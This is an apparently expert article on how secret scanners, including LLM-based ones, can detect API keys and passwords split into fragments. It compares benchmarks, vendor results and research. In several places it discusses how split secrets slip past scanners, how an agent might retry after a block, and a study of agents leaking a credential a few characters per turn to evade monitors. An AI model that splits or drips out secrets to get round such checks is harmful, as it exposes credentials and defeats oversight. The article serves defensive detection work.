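Existing benchmarks don't show how often secrets are split either. SecretBench's contents were selected with regular expressions, so a secret that no expression could match whole had little chance of being included. The recall that Basak and colleagues measured on it therefore mostly reflects unsplit secrets. Even a benchmark that included split secrets from old code would mostly contain ones split by accident.

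A drop in alerts also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a team starts blocking commits that contain secrets, and alerts fall from 80 a month to 40. Half of the leaks may have stopped, or some may have continued in a form that the scanner can't match. The team would need a different detection method to tell which happened.

A deliberate split is also harder to review than a line that a developer has exempted in *detect-secrets*, because it leaves no comment to search for.

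When a scanner blocks text, whoever submitted it finds out immediately and can try again in another form. Ding and colleagues warned of a related danger in 2020: someone could submit repeated guesses to a blocking scanner and learn from its responses which ones were real production secrets. They chose to alert their security staff instead, mainly because a faulty blocker could stop every developer in the company from working. An alert that goes only to security staff doesn't tell an agent that its text was caught, but by the time staff read the alert, the secret is already in the code.

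## Can a split secret be pieced together without an LLM?

A split secret can often be pieced together without an LLM if something shows which pieces belong together. Source code contains the instructions for joining them, and an organisation that already knows its secrets can check text for pieces of them. Programs that use this information give the same result every time and cost little to run, so an LLM scanner helps only with splits that these programs can't undo.

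### Computing the value that a program will build

Compilers, which translate source code into a form the computer can run, often do some of a program's arithmetic in advance. For example, a compiler can replace `60 * 60` with 3600. This is called constant folding. It also works on text, and a scanner can do it before matching patterns.

Suppose an invented service, Acme, issues keys that consist of `acme_` and 16 lower-case letters or digits, and a scanner looks for them with the rule `\bacme_[a-z0-9]{16}\b`. This code contains an Acme key in two pieces:

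```
head = "acme_7f3k"
tail = "9qd2x8mw4zpt"
client = connect(key=head + tail)
```

Neither string matches on its own. A scanner with a parser for the language can still find the key:

1. It turns the code into a tree, in which `head + tail` is an addition with two names below it.
2. It looks up where the code sets each name and checks that nothing changes the value afterwards.
3. It replaces the names with their strings and carries out the addition, which gives `acme_7f3k9qd2x8mw4zpt`.
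4. It runs its ordinary rules on the result, and the Acme rule matches.

Looking up the names is a simple case of data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program. This gets harder when the code sets `tail` in another file, or when `tail` can hold either of two strings depending on a condition. In the second case, the scanner has to test both possibilities.

A simpler method, which needs no parser, is to delete quotation marks, plus signs and line breaks, then scan the text again. This rejoins a key written as two adjacent strings, or a long token that has wrapped onto a second line of a log. It fails on the code above because the text `tail =` is between the halves. It can also join the end of a key to the next word, so that a fixed-length rule no longer matches.

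*Why Does Your Data Leak?* (Zuo, Lin and Zhang, 2019) is the largest test of data-flow analysis on embedded keys. It used a tool called LeakScope to analyse 1,609,983 free Android apps. LeakScope starts where an app uses a key. The paper lists 32 functions that take a key or a related setting as input, all supplied by Amazon, Google and Microsoft for connecting apps to their clouds. One app built the input to Microsoft's storage function from four strings. Two were labels in the code, `DefaultEndpointsProtocol=http;AccountName=` and `;AccountKey=`. The other two, the account's name and key, came from the app's resources, which the code referred to only by number.

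LeakScope works backwards from the function's input and records every instruction and variable that contributes to it, including those in other functions. It then goes forward through the recorded steps and computes the text without running the app, using prepared descriptions of what each string operation does, such as appending one string to another or reading a numbered string from a resource file.

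In ordinary apps, LeakScope worked out the value in 2,646 of the 3,280 places where an app supplied an Amazon secret key (81%). In apps whose developers had obfuscated the code, for example by giving everything in it a meaningless name, it succeeded in 197 of 277 places (71%). The whole project took 6,895 hours of processor time, or about 15 seconds per app.

These success rates don't measure recall for split secrets, because they include keys that an app stored in one piece and leave out any key that reached a cloud through a function not on the list. The paper's totals are also easy to misread. About 97% of the 631,551 strings that LeakScope computed were settings for Google's Firebase service, such as app IDs and database addresses. Zuo and colleagues found 17,299 vulnerabilities in 15,098 apps, but only 785 of the vulnerabilities involved a powerful key that the developer should have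 kept out of the app. The rest were badly set permissions.

Most failures occurred because the app either fetched the value from the internet or protected it with cryptography. A fetched key isn't a leak, since it isn't in the code. But a key that the app decrypts on the user's phone is a missed leak, because anyone who has the app has everything needed to recover it.

Four years earlier, *Harvesting developer credentials in Android apps* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2015) presented CredMiner, which also recovers keys that apps assemble at run time, but executes the part of the program that builds the key instead of simulating it. More recently, Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl analysed 10,331 Android and iOS apps and found leaked secrets on both systems, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*. Developers often removed a secret from a later version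 but forgot to revoke it, so a key pieced together from an old version may still work.

Starting from the function could also help a scanner catch passwords that don't look like passwords. Whatever reaches the password input of a database function is a password, so a scanner could flag `blue-kettle` there without knowing a format or calculating entropy.

All of this requires reasonably complete code in a language the scanner can parse. An agent's session also contains log lines, chat messages and half-finished edits, which have no instructions for putting a split secret back together.

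### Joining matches, blocks and streams

A credential with several parts is easier to handle than a key cut in half, because each part can match its own rule. Gitleaks has composite rules for such pairs, which don't have to limit the distance between the two matches, according to its release notes. In Context7's summary of Betterleaks' documentation, an example rule reports an AWS key ID only if a 40-character string that could be the secret key is within five lines of it.

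GitHub's same-file rule also doesn't limit the distance between the two parts, but someone must have pushed both to the repository, according to *シークレット スキャン検出スコープ* in the Japanese edition of GitHub's documentation. GitHub raises no alert if the ID is in the repository and the secret key is in a log.

Some scanners return the parts of a credential together. In an example from GitGuardian's *Secrets Detection Engine*, the scanner extracts the user name, password, host and port from six lines of database settings. The other settings provide context that a password alone lacks, and the scanner can check each part. For instance, it discards the result if the host is the developer's own machine or if the user name and password are nearly the same. But it reads one document at a time, such as a set of code changes or a Slack message, so it won't connect a user name in one message with a password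 in the next.

A rule can also tolerate a gap between a keyword and its value. The documentation for MongoDB's scanner, Kingfisher, has this pattern for AWS secret keys, shown here on one line:

`aws(?:.|[\n\r]){0,32}?\b([A-Za-z0-9/+=]{40})\b`

The middle part allows up to 32 characters between "aws" and the value, including line breaks (`[\n\r]`), so the pattern finds a key on the line below its label. But the key itself must be 40 unbroken characters, so the pattern misses a key split into two pieces.

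Encoding can hide a secret that is otherwise complete. In base64, the dummy AWS key ID becomes `QUtJQUlPU0ZPRE5ON0VYQU1QTEU=`, which doesn't contain `AKIA`, so the scanner has to decode it first. Betterleaks decodes base64, hexadecimal, the percent encoding used in web addresses and Unicode escapes, according to AppSec Santa. By default it makes up to five passes, in case one encoding is inside another. GitHub detects base64 versions of only some secrets. Its changelog announced base64 detection for four kinds of GitHub's own tokens, and its *Supported secret scanning patterns* now lists whether this detection is available for each of 532 patterns. It isn't available for the 1Password and Adafruit keys at the top of the list. A scanner that both joins fragments and decodes them should join them first, because half of an encoded key decodes to at most half of the key.

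When a scanner cuts a file into blocks, it can split a secret between two of them. Overlapping the blocks prevents this. A secret of L characters needs an overlap of L − 1 characters, so 39 are enough for a 40-character token. Larger blocks also make these splits less common. *keyhog-scanner 0.5.40* cuts up only files of more than 64 mebibytes, and most source files are far smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to a chat reply that arrives in small pieces. To catch 40-character tokens, a filter can hold back the latest 39 characters and release each one only when enough text has followed to rule out a match. If the model writes 200 characters a second, the reader sees everything about a fifth of a second late. Holding back enough text to catch a 3,200-character private key would delay the reply by 16 seconds, so the filter should instead withhold everything from the key's header line onwards.

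For secrets with a fixed prefix, the filter only has to pause when the latest characters could be the start of a secret, such as `gh` or `ghp_`, so most text passes without noticeable delay. Generic secrets have no such prefix, so the filter has to wait at least until the end of each long string.

Saved output is simpler, because the scanner can join the pieces before scanning. Betterleaks treats text piped into it as a single file. But the log must contain only the reply's text, since a timestamp between two pieces would break the key again. When an agent edits a file, the scanner can check the whole file after each change, because pattern matching is fast enough to reread the same lines many times.

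None of these methods joins two halves of a key that are in different files or messages. Testing every combination with the issuing service isn't practical, but some tokens contain a checksum, a few characters calculated from the others. GitGuardian uses these checksums to reject mistyped or invented tokens. A scanner could also use them to test combinations of fragments on its own machine. A wrong combination passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion attempts. In a project with 1,000 short strings, a false match among the pairs would be very unlikely, and testing all ordered triples would produce about 0.2 false matches on average. The method works only for formats that have a checksum, which excludes passwords.

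### Searching for secrets that the organisation already knows

An organisation that keeps a central store of its secrets can search for those exact values. GitHub does something similar, labelling an alert if the same secret has also appeared in another of the organisation's repositories or, for keys in a provider's format, in public. GitHub's check works only after its scanner has found the whole secret at least once.

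To find fragments, the scanner lists every run of k consecutive characters in each secret. A secret of n characters contains n − k + 1 such runs, so a 40-character key has 33 runs of 8 characters. The scanner then moves through the text one character at a time and checks whether the next k characters are on the list.

The choice of k is a compromise, because short pieces catch smaller fragments but also match by accident. For N random secrets in base64, which has 64 symbols, and T positions in random text, the expected number of accidental matches is:

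T × N × (n − k + 1) / 64ᵏ

For 10,000 secrets of 40 characters and a billion positions, k = 8 gives a numerator of 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 33, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴, and a denominator of 64⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The fraction is then about 1.2. With k = 12, it is about 6 in 100 million.

| Piece length (k) | Accidental matches expected | Catches every split into |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,100 | 7 fragments or fewer |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5 fragments or fewer |
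| 10 | 0.0003 | 4 fragments or fewer |
| 12 | 0.00000006 | 3 fragments or fewer |

The last column follows from the length of the key. If a 40-character key is split into five fragments, at least one fragment has 8 or more characters, so a search with k = 8 finds that fragment wherever the cuts are.

A smaller search can use shorter pieces. The software that runs an agent can often limit the search to the credentials it gave the agent. With 20 credentials and million-character sessions, k = 6 produces an accidental match in only about one session in 100.

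Real text isn't random, so the number of false alarms will be higher. Tokens from one service share a prefix, and a piece that is mostly prefix will match other people's tokens too. Passwords are worse, since the pieces of `blue-kettle` include the ordinary word `kettle`. A team can reduce the problem by leaving prefixes and ordinary words off the list, and by removing any piece that also occurs in a large sample of harmless code. The method therefore works well for long random keys but poorly for the passwords that pattern scanners also miss.

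Unlike an ordinary alert, a match shows which secret the piece belongs to and where in the secret it goes. If one file contains characters 1 to 22 of a 40-character key and a chat message contains characters 23 to 40, the scanner can report that the whole key is exposed, even though neither piece looks like a secret. If only 12 characters have leaked, the other 28 still have 64²⁸ possible values, which is too many to guess, so replacing the key is less urgent.

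The search finds only exact copies, so it misses fragments that someone has reversed, encoded or interleaved with other characters. It also misses fragments shorter than k. The scanner can decode the text first or add encoded forms of each secret to the list, but it can't cover every change.

The list is also dangerous to keep because it contains every secret in pieces. Ding and colleagues stored hashes of whole secrets for this reason, but hashing protects short pieces much less. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of 8 base64 characters. A single graphics card can make 10 billion guesses a second against common hash functions, so an attacker who stole the list could try them all in about 8 hours.

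A GitHub token begins with `ghp_`, so its first 12-character piece has only 8 unknown letters and digits. At that speed, an attacker can try every combination of those in about 6 hours, compared with about 15,000 years for every string of 12 characters. Each later piece overlaps with the one before it and adds one new character, which takes at most 62 guesses. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a separate secret key into the calculation. The attacker can't check any guess without that key, so the team has to store the key away from the list.

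Finally, the scanner can search only for secrets on its list. If an agent creates a new database password during a session and writes half of it into each of two files, the scanner will miss it until the organisation adds the password to the list.

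## How do LLM scanners work, and how well do they judge whole secrets?

An LLM scanner can judge a string by its context as well as its characters. For example, `blue-kettle` looks harmless in a list of colours, but after `PGPASSWORD=` it is almost certainly a password. Researchers have mostly tested this on secrets written in one piece, which are easier to find than split ones.

Some LLM scanners give a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, written instructions (a prompt), and the model returns a label or a list. Others use a language model that returns only a score, and they raise an alert if the score exceeds a set limit. Engineers can often improve either kind of model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples.

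### Candidate filters and direct readers

Take this invented snippet:

```
# Format used in the docs: acme_abcd1234abcd1234
client = acme.Client("acme_7f3k9qd2x8mw4zpt")
db = connect("db.example.com", "reports", "blue-kettle")
```

Suppose the first scanner has only the rule for Acme keys. It matches the strings on the first two lines and nothing on the third.

A candidate filter is an LLM scanner that judges only the strings a first scanner has picked out. It receives each match with some text around it and decides whether that match is a secret. A direct reader receives the text itself, with an instruction to list any secrets in it. If both models judge correctly, the results look like this:

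| | Candidate filter | Direct reader |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Each Acme match in turn, with nearby text | All three lines |
| `acme_abcd1234abcd1234` | Not a secret | Not listed |
| `acme_7f3k9qd2x8mw4zpt` | Secret | Line 2, API key |
| `blue-kettle` | No verdict | Line 3, database password |

The first scanner didn't pick out the password, so the filter returns a verdict only on the Acme key, even though the text it receives may well include the password. A candidate filter can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't find a secret that the first scanner missed.

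Adding a filter can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. If the first scanner finds 80 of 100 secrets and the filter keeps 95% of them, 76 remain. Even a perfect filter behind both Gitleaks and TruffleHog would have raised no alert for the 19% of Apiiro's Claude Code files that both scanners missed.

An LLM scanner that reads the text directly doesn't have this limit, but it has to examine far more harmless text, and any line of it could trigger a false alarm.

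### Tests on source code

In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), Rahman, Wahab and colleagues tested models as filters for candidate secrets from SecretBench, a dataset collected with 761 regular expressions. Each model received a candidate string and a window of 200 characters around it, and had to answer "Secret" or "Non-sensitive". The test set contained 1,500 secrets and 1,500 non-secrets.

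The study's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two figures. A scanner with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 55%. The formula can also use counts directly:

F1 = 2 × secrets found / (2 × secrets found + false alarms + misses)

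The best model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It found 1,463 of the 1,500 secrets, missed 37 and raised 4 false alarms. These counts give an F1 of 2,926 / 2,967, or 0.986, close to the 0.985 that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Model | F1 with no examples in the prompt | F1 with several examples | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.843 | 0.939 | – |
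| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.838 | 0.880 | – |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.791 | 0.985 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.503 | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.405 | 0.456 | 0.947 |

Without fine-tuning or examples, the five small models in the study did about as well as random guessing. After fine-tuning on 24,000 labelled strings, all five scored higher than GPT-4o with examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current large models would do. Context made less difference than training, and giving LLaMA 300 characters of it instead of 200 raised its F1 by only 0.003.

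A regular expression had already found every string in the test, so the 97.5% recall is the share of secrets the model kept from those it received. It doesn't measure how many of a repository's secrets the whole system would find. The paper also compares its models with a scanner that uses only regular expressions, which would have 50% precision on this test because the researchers made half the test items secrets.

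The test may also have been easier than it looks. The average secret in SecretBench appears more than three times. Rahman and colleagues describe dividing their strings into training and test sets but don't mention keeping copies of the same secret in the same set. If copies were in both sets, the model could have recognised some strings from training instead of judging them from context.

Passwords also had little effect on the score, since a random sample of 1,500 secrets from SecretBench would contain only about 15. Rahman and colleagues describe a login function that compares the user's input with "user123" and "password". They count it as a success that the model ignored both strings, because such strings lack the complexity and randomness of real secrets. Ignoring them is reasonable in sample code, but a filter that has learned to do so could also discard a password like `blue-kettle`.

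The researchers examined the 37 misses by hand. In some cases they disagreed with the dataset's labels, which count certain public keys as sensitive. In others, a long private key exceeded the model's input limit, and doubling the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced these misses. LLMs are used for their sensitivity to context, but this also led the model to classify a few of the missed strings differently when they appeared in different code.

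### Tests on issue reports

Programmers report bugs and ask for help in issue reports, which mix ordinary sentences with code, logs and pasted commands. These reports resemble the text of an agent's session more than source code does. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, surveyed 50 software workers recruited through their own networks and online communities, and found that none used an automated tool to look for secrets in issue reports.

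The researchers applied the same 761 regular expressions to public GitHub issues, then used 22 more to remove known harmless matches, such as commit IDs. They labelled the remaining 54,148 candidates by hand from context, without trying any on a live service. About 11% were secrets. A second person independently labelled 1,000 of the candidates and agreed on 99.4%.

Their prompt defines secrets as keys, tokens, passwords and similar values, and tells the model to treat placeholders, masked values and public keys as harmless. It also tells the model to treat a realistic key as harmless if the code clearly marks it as a dummy, for instance by naming the variable `test_key`. This removes many false alarms, but programmers sometimes put working keys in variables with such names.

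The best model, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, had an F1 of 94.5% on 8,123 test candidates. GPT-4o reached 80.1% when given examples, with recall nearly as high as Qwen's, but about 30% of its alerts were false. CodeBERT, a much smaller model trained on code and English, scored 92.7% after fine-tuning, so most of the benefit didn't require a large model.

Ahmed and colleagues also turned the criteria in their prompt into fixed rules and combined them with the regular expressions. The rules had a precision of 25% and a recall of 73%. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned more about context than the researchers could easily write as rules.

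The researchers then tested their approach on 1,489 issue reports from 178 real repositories. Thirty of the reports contained secrets, and the F1 for finding secrets was 64.2%. The abstract gives an F1 of 81.6%, which is a macro average, meaning that it gives equal weight to the F1 for finding secrets and the F1 for recognising harmless text. The F1 for harmless text was about 99%, since recognising it is easy when 98% of the reports are harmless. The 81.6% therefore isn't comparable with the earlier 94.5%.

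| | Dataset test (Qwen-7B) | 178 real repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 8,123 | 1,489 |
| Real secrets | 888 | 30 |
| False alarms | 46 | 25 |
| Misses | 52 | 4 |
| Precision | 94.8% | 51.0% |
| Recall | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| F1 for secrets | 94.5% | 64.2% |

Nearly half the alerts in the real repositories were false. Secrets were rarer there than in the dataset, which alone would have lowered precision to about 75%. The rest of the drop came from the model's false alarm rate, which rose from 0.6% of harmless items to 1.7%. The recall figure is uncertain because it is based on 30 secrets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%.

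Ahmed and colleagues checked for secrets that the regular expressions had missed by reading 500 randomly chosen issue reports, including some that no expression had flagged. They found none and concluded that the expressions find nearly every secret in this kind of text. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, since finding none in 500 is compatible with up to about 0.6% of reports containing a missed secret. If the expressions find a secret in 2% of reports, as in the 178 repositories, they could still be missing almost a quarter of the total.

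### GitHub's experiments

GitHub has used language models in its secret scanning since 2024 and has published more about its failures than most vendors. It uses the models for secrets with no predictable format, mainly passwords, and regular expressions for provider keys, according to its *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026).

GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes the first version of its scanner, in which an LLM read files more or less directly. The prompt contained general information about leaked passwords, the file's location and contents, a few worked examples, and a strict output format that other software could process. GitHub chose GPT-3.5-Turbo because it was cheap enough to run at scale.

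This version did reasonably well on GitHub's own test cases, but it failed badly in some of the first customers' repositories because the model couldn't interpret file types and structures that differ from ordinary programming languages. The test cases had included too few such files to reveal the problem. GitHub added customers' reports to the tests and used the larger GPT-4 to write more cases, based on existing alerts in open-source projects.

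The engineers then tried several ways to improve the results:

- They put the same question to the model many times and combined the answers. This made the results more consistent but had no material effect on precision, perhaps because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.
- They used GPT-4 to check the candidates that GPT-3.5-Turbo had found. Precision rose without a loss of recall, but the extra model needed more computing power.
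- They developed a prompt that combined worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, using a Microsoft technique that draws lessons from a model's past attempts. Precision rose and recall fell slightly.

GitHub combined these methods in the public preview, using a direct reader to find candidates and GPT-4 as a candidate filter to judge them. To save resources, it also stopped scanning files that it expected to contain no credentials or to be incomprehensible to the model, including code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path. Any real password in those files would raise no alert, however good the model was.

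Before the full release, GitHub rescanned some of the preview customers' repositories and compared the new alerts with the earlier ones. False alarms fell by as much as 94%, and GitHub reports that very few real passwords disappeared from the alerts. This comparison can't reveal passwords that both versions missed.

In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* announced a new verification step for candidate secrets found by the company's AI detector. The step sends the LLM selected evidence of how the code uses each value, rather than the whole file. For example, a program may store a string in a variable and later pass it to a database or put it in the login header of a web request. Such a string is much more likely to be a secret than a random-looking identifier that nothing uses to log in.

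The new step removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. GitHub's post gives the size of the set as "hundreds" in two places and as 1,500 in another. No whole number of alerts out of 1,500 gives 75.76%, so the 1,500 may be rounded.

The size of the test matters less than the choice of alerts. A test that contains only false alarms can't show how many real secrets a filter discards, because a filter that rejected every candidate would remove 100% of the false alarms along with all the real secrets. GitHub says that detection performance remained strong but gives no figure for recall.

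GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, published in August 2026, describes a better procedure. Before each experiment, the team set a maximum acceptable loss of recall and rejected any version that exceeded it, even if precision improved greatly. They changed one major part at a time, such as the prompt or the model, and recorded each version so they could tell what caused each result. The final system removed 95% of the false alarms in a test dataset and stayed within the recall limit, which GitHub doesn't publish. GitHub says the result justifies a live trial but doesn't prove how the system would work in practice.

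The same post describes an error specific to candidate filters, in which the model sometimes judged the wrong string because a nearby value had a name that looked more relevant to security. The invented Acme snippet could cause a similar error because it has a sample key just above the real one. If the model is asked about the real key but judges the sample key, it can give a sensible explanation and still clear a working secret. Tests can't reveal this error if each item contains only one possible secret.

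GitHub also warns against treating closed alerts as evidence of whether a secret was real. A developer may close an alert because the key has been replaced, the team accepts the risk, or the alert is blocking other work. The June test relied on customers' confirmations that alerts were false, and GitHub doesn't say whether anyone rechecked them. If some of those alerts were real, the test would have counted discarding real secrets as a success for the new step.

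GitHub's newest detector works more like a candidate filter. Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) reports that regular expressions first pick out strings that resemble credentials. A fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a compact language model, then scores each string using the file path, credential type, variable names and nearby text.

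GitHub built the training data from customer feedback, examples in repositories, and synthetic examples of difficult cases, such as checksums and public keys. Before dividing the data into training and test sets, the team grouped items that shared a repository or a candidate value. This keeps copies of the same secret from appearing in both sets, which may have happened in Rahman and colleagues' test.

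On the same public code, the new system had 13% higher precision and 19% higher recall than GitHub's previous LLM system. The report doesn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If the old recall was 60%, the new one could be 71% or 79%. The report also doesn't explain how GitHub counted secrets that both systems missed, which is needed to calculate either system's true recall.

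A candidate filter can have higher recall than the system it replaces if the first stage is broad enough. GitHub can use loose expressions that match many harmless strings because ModernBERT removes most of the false alarms afterwards. But a secret that matches none of the expressions never reaches the model.

In a trial with customers, the share of alerts they accepted rose by 11.5%. GitHub weighted this figure by repository owner so that a few customers who closed large batches of alerts wouldn't dominate it. The trial reflects how useful customers found the alerts they received, but it doesn't cover secrets that raised no alert.

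GitHub has also begun a limited preview that uses the classifier to block passwords before they enter a repository. It expects this to more than double the number of secrets it can stop at that point, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). The preview has no published results yet.

### Small models from other vendors

Several security companies have built scanners around small language models that customers can run on their own machines. The cloud security firm Wiz fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters and claims 86% precision and 82% recall for it in *Lean and Mean*. SpecterOps' *What's Your Secret?* (2025) introduces DeepPass2, which looks for passwords in free-form text as well as keys with a fixed structure. It combines regular expressions with a fine-tuned BERT-family model, and an LLM checks the results.

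Entro, which sells secret-detection software, runs its rules and its language model side by side, so that either can find a secret the other misses. Entro's *From Rules to Context* explains that for ambiguous strings such as passwords, the two must agree more strongly before the system raises an alert. This reduces false alarms but weakens the model's advantage on passwords that the rules don't recognise. Entro claims 91% precision and 90% recall in *From Rules to Contextual Hybrid Secret Scanning with SLMs*. Wiz's and Entro's figures are claims about their own products and come from different data, so they don't show which scanner is better.

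Factory, a company whose coding agents are called Droids, has published more detailed results for a scanner that checks agents' commits. *Droid Shield 2.0* (Sima, 2026) describes two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. One filters the strings that Factory's pattern scanner has flagged. The other looks for missed secrets by reading the lines that the scanner did not flag, along with the surrounding code. Factory tested both on CredData, the public collection of labelled strings. It kept whole repositories out of the training data after finding that holding out only individual files left too much overlap between training and test data.

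Factory replaces each detected value with asterisks before passing it to the candidate filter, so the model has to judge from context alone. On a test set of 90 real secrets and 340 false alarms, it kept 77 of the secrets and cleared 227 of the false alarms. It discarded 14% of the secrets that the pattern scanner had caught, compared with 2.5% for the best model in Rahman and colleagues' study. The masking may explain part of the difference, since the model can't tell a row of x's from a random key. Sima says that masking limits the model's accuracy.

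Factory set the filter's limit by counting one lost secret as heavily as five cleared false alarms. The filter cleared 227 false alarms and lost 13 secrets, so it scores 227 − 5 × 13, or 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without fine-tuning, cleared 259 false alarms, kept 72 secrets and lost 18, so it scores 259 − 5 × 18, or 169. Factory emphasises that its own model kept the most secrets, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better by the formula Factory chose.

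Factory's other model can find secrets that the pattern scanner misses, which a candidate filter can't do. Its test set contained 427 real secrets of this kind and 427 harmless lines. At the threshold Factory uses in its product, the model found 88% of the secrets and gave false warnings on 7% of the harmless lines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% with the same rate of false warnings, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A stricter threshold lowered the Factory model's rate of false warnings to 2.8% but also reduced the share of secrets it found to 70%.

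Passwords were the largest group in the data for this model, making up 43% of the candidate strings. The results are therefore better evidence about secrets like `blue-kettle` than tests on SecretBench, although they come from the company that makes the product. The model receives only lines that a second, broader filter selects because they might contain a secret, and Factory chose most of the test lines by searching for words associated with secrets. A password on a line with no such word may never reach the model.

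## Can an LLM scanner find a split secret?

An LLM scanner could probably find some split secrets that other programs miss, because names and comments often indicate which pieces belong together. But researchers don't appear to have published measurements of any LLM scanner's recall on split secrets, so the case for using one is based on reasoning and results from related tasks.

### Noticing, joining and judging

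Suppose a project contains these two files, with the invented Acme key from earlier:

```
# deploy.yaml
acme_key_start: acme_7f3k
acme_key_rest: 9qd2x8mw4zpt

# report.py
parts = load("deploy.yaml")
client = acme.login(build_key(parts))
```

Neither value matches the Acme rule. Constant folding also fails unless the scanner accounts for `load` reading values from another file and for what `build_key` does with them. A person would recognise the key at once, because the names describe two parts of an Acme key and `report.py` later passes them to a login function.

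To find the key, a scanner has to detect that the two values belong together, join them in the right order, and assess whether the result is a real secret. An LLM can attempt all three steps, but is only really needed for the first.

The model could reply with just two locations, lines 2 and 3 of `deploy.yaml`. An ordinary program would then copy the values, join them into `acme_7f3k9qd2x8mw4zpt` and run the Acme rule, which matches. If the order is unclear, the program can try every order. Four fragments have only 24 possible orders, far fewer than the combinations of all the strings in a project, so a few irrelevant strings in the model's list do little harm.

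Matching also removes false alarms. Code constantly joins harmless strings, such as the domain and path of a web address. If the model reports such a pair by mistake, the program can drop it because the joined string won't fit any key format.

Matching the joined value against a rule doesn't work for passwords. If the two values were `blue-` and `kettle`, no rule would match the result, and the alert would have to rely on the model's judgement that the result is passed to a login function. The program may also fail to join the pieces correctly if `build_key` does more than concatenate them. In both cases the scanner can still show a person the two locations, so an alert depends on the model finding the pieces. Joining them and matching the result makes the alert more reliable.

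LLMs also make mistakes when they copy strings. In SpecterOps' test for DeepPass2, an LLM had to list the passwords, all of them unsplit, in short passages of AI-generated text. Of about 1,790 passwords, it returned 1,197 exactly (67%), gave overlapping but inexact answers for 382 (21%), and missed 211 (12%). SpecterOps' recall figure of 85% leaves out the inexact answers.

Joining fragments adds another source of error. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a benchmark in which LLMs rewrite deliberately unreadable JavaScript, includes a program that prints three pieces of its input in the order third, first, second. One model's version changed the order to second, first, third. This single example doesn't show how often models make such errors. If a model swapped two of the later fragments of an Acme key, the result would still match the rule but would not be the key. A validity check would reject it,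 even though the model had found a real leak.

### Direct evidence

15 Research Lab's *Effectiveness of Secrets Detection in AI Agent Pipelines* (2026) gives detection rates of 8% to 19% for keys split across messages or tool calls, but these figures are unusable. The article doesn't identify the five tools or describe any of them as an LLM. It also names no author, publishes no data, and promotes a product. Mishra's GitHub Autopilot includes an LLM, but Mishra had no funded account with a model provider and left that part untested.

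The closest experiment comes from Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, who studied agents that reveal a credential a little at a time. They wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In each one, between four and eight turns tried to extract a small part of the secret. They then compared several detectors:

| Detector | Conversations caught | Harmless replies or sessions blocked |
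|---|---|---|
| Search for the secret's text | 0% | 0% |
| Alarm on planted fake credentials | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, judging each turn separately | 12% | 4% |
| Cumulative score over the conversation | 90% | 0% |

Llama Guard is an LLM that Meta trained to classify unsafe messages in general. The cumulative monitor instead scores how much better each reply fits the real secret than it fits 16 decoys, and adds the score to a running total. Each reply can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits. The monitor blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits, so it needs at least three turns. In practice it acted at around turn 9, after part of the secret had leaked.

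The gap between 12% and 90% may not be due only to reading the whole conversation, because the cumulative monitor also has the secret to compare with. This makes it more like a search for known secrets than an LLM scanner that has to recognise an unfamiliar key. The most useful comparison would be an LLM that reads all 20 turns together without knowing the secret, but the experiment doesn't include one.

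Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 90% runs from about 79% to 96%. In the conversations the monitor missed, the extraction attempts came near the start, and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit. The monitor also doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, which is where agents mostly use credentials.

### Evidence from related tasks

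Some credentials consist of several complete values, and an LLM can find many of these. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined JavaScript that one organisation's websites sent to visitors' browsers. To log in to Microsoft's Azure cloud as an application, a program needs a secret and three identifiers that aren't secret by themselves. Of the 86 applications that exposed an Azure secret, 63 had all four values in the same code.

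Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read the code directly and found 166 of 194 secrets (86%), with 30 false alarms. It also listed 220 of the 249 accompanying identifiers (88%). This is encouraging, but each identifier was a complete string, usually labelled, and the count doesn't show whether the model matched it to the right secret. The 86% is also too high because the model helped build the list of 194. An analyst added 27 secrets the model had missed, but any that both missed aren't on the list.

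The same data contain a closer parallel to noticing a split secret. In 37 cases, a developer had encrypted a credential and left the decryption key beside it. Neither value shows the credential, but anyone with both can recover it. Claude flagged 32 of the encrypted values without having to decrypt them. However, Gorijala's pattern-based scanner found all 37, because the encryption library starts its output with a recognisable prefix. An LLM is useful mainly when the fragments of a split secret have no recognisable pattern like this.

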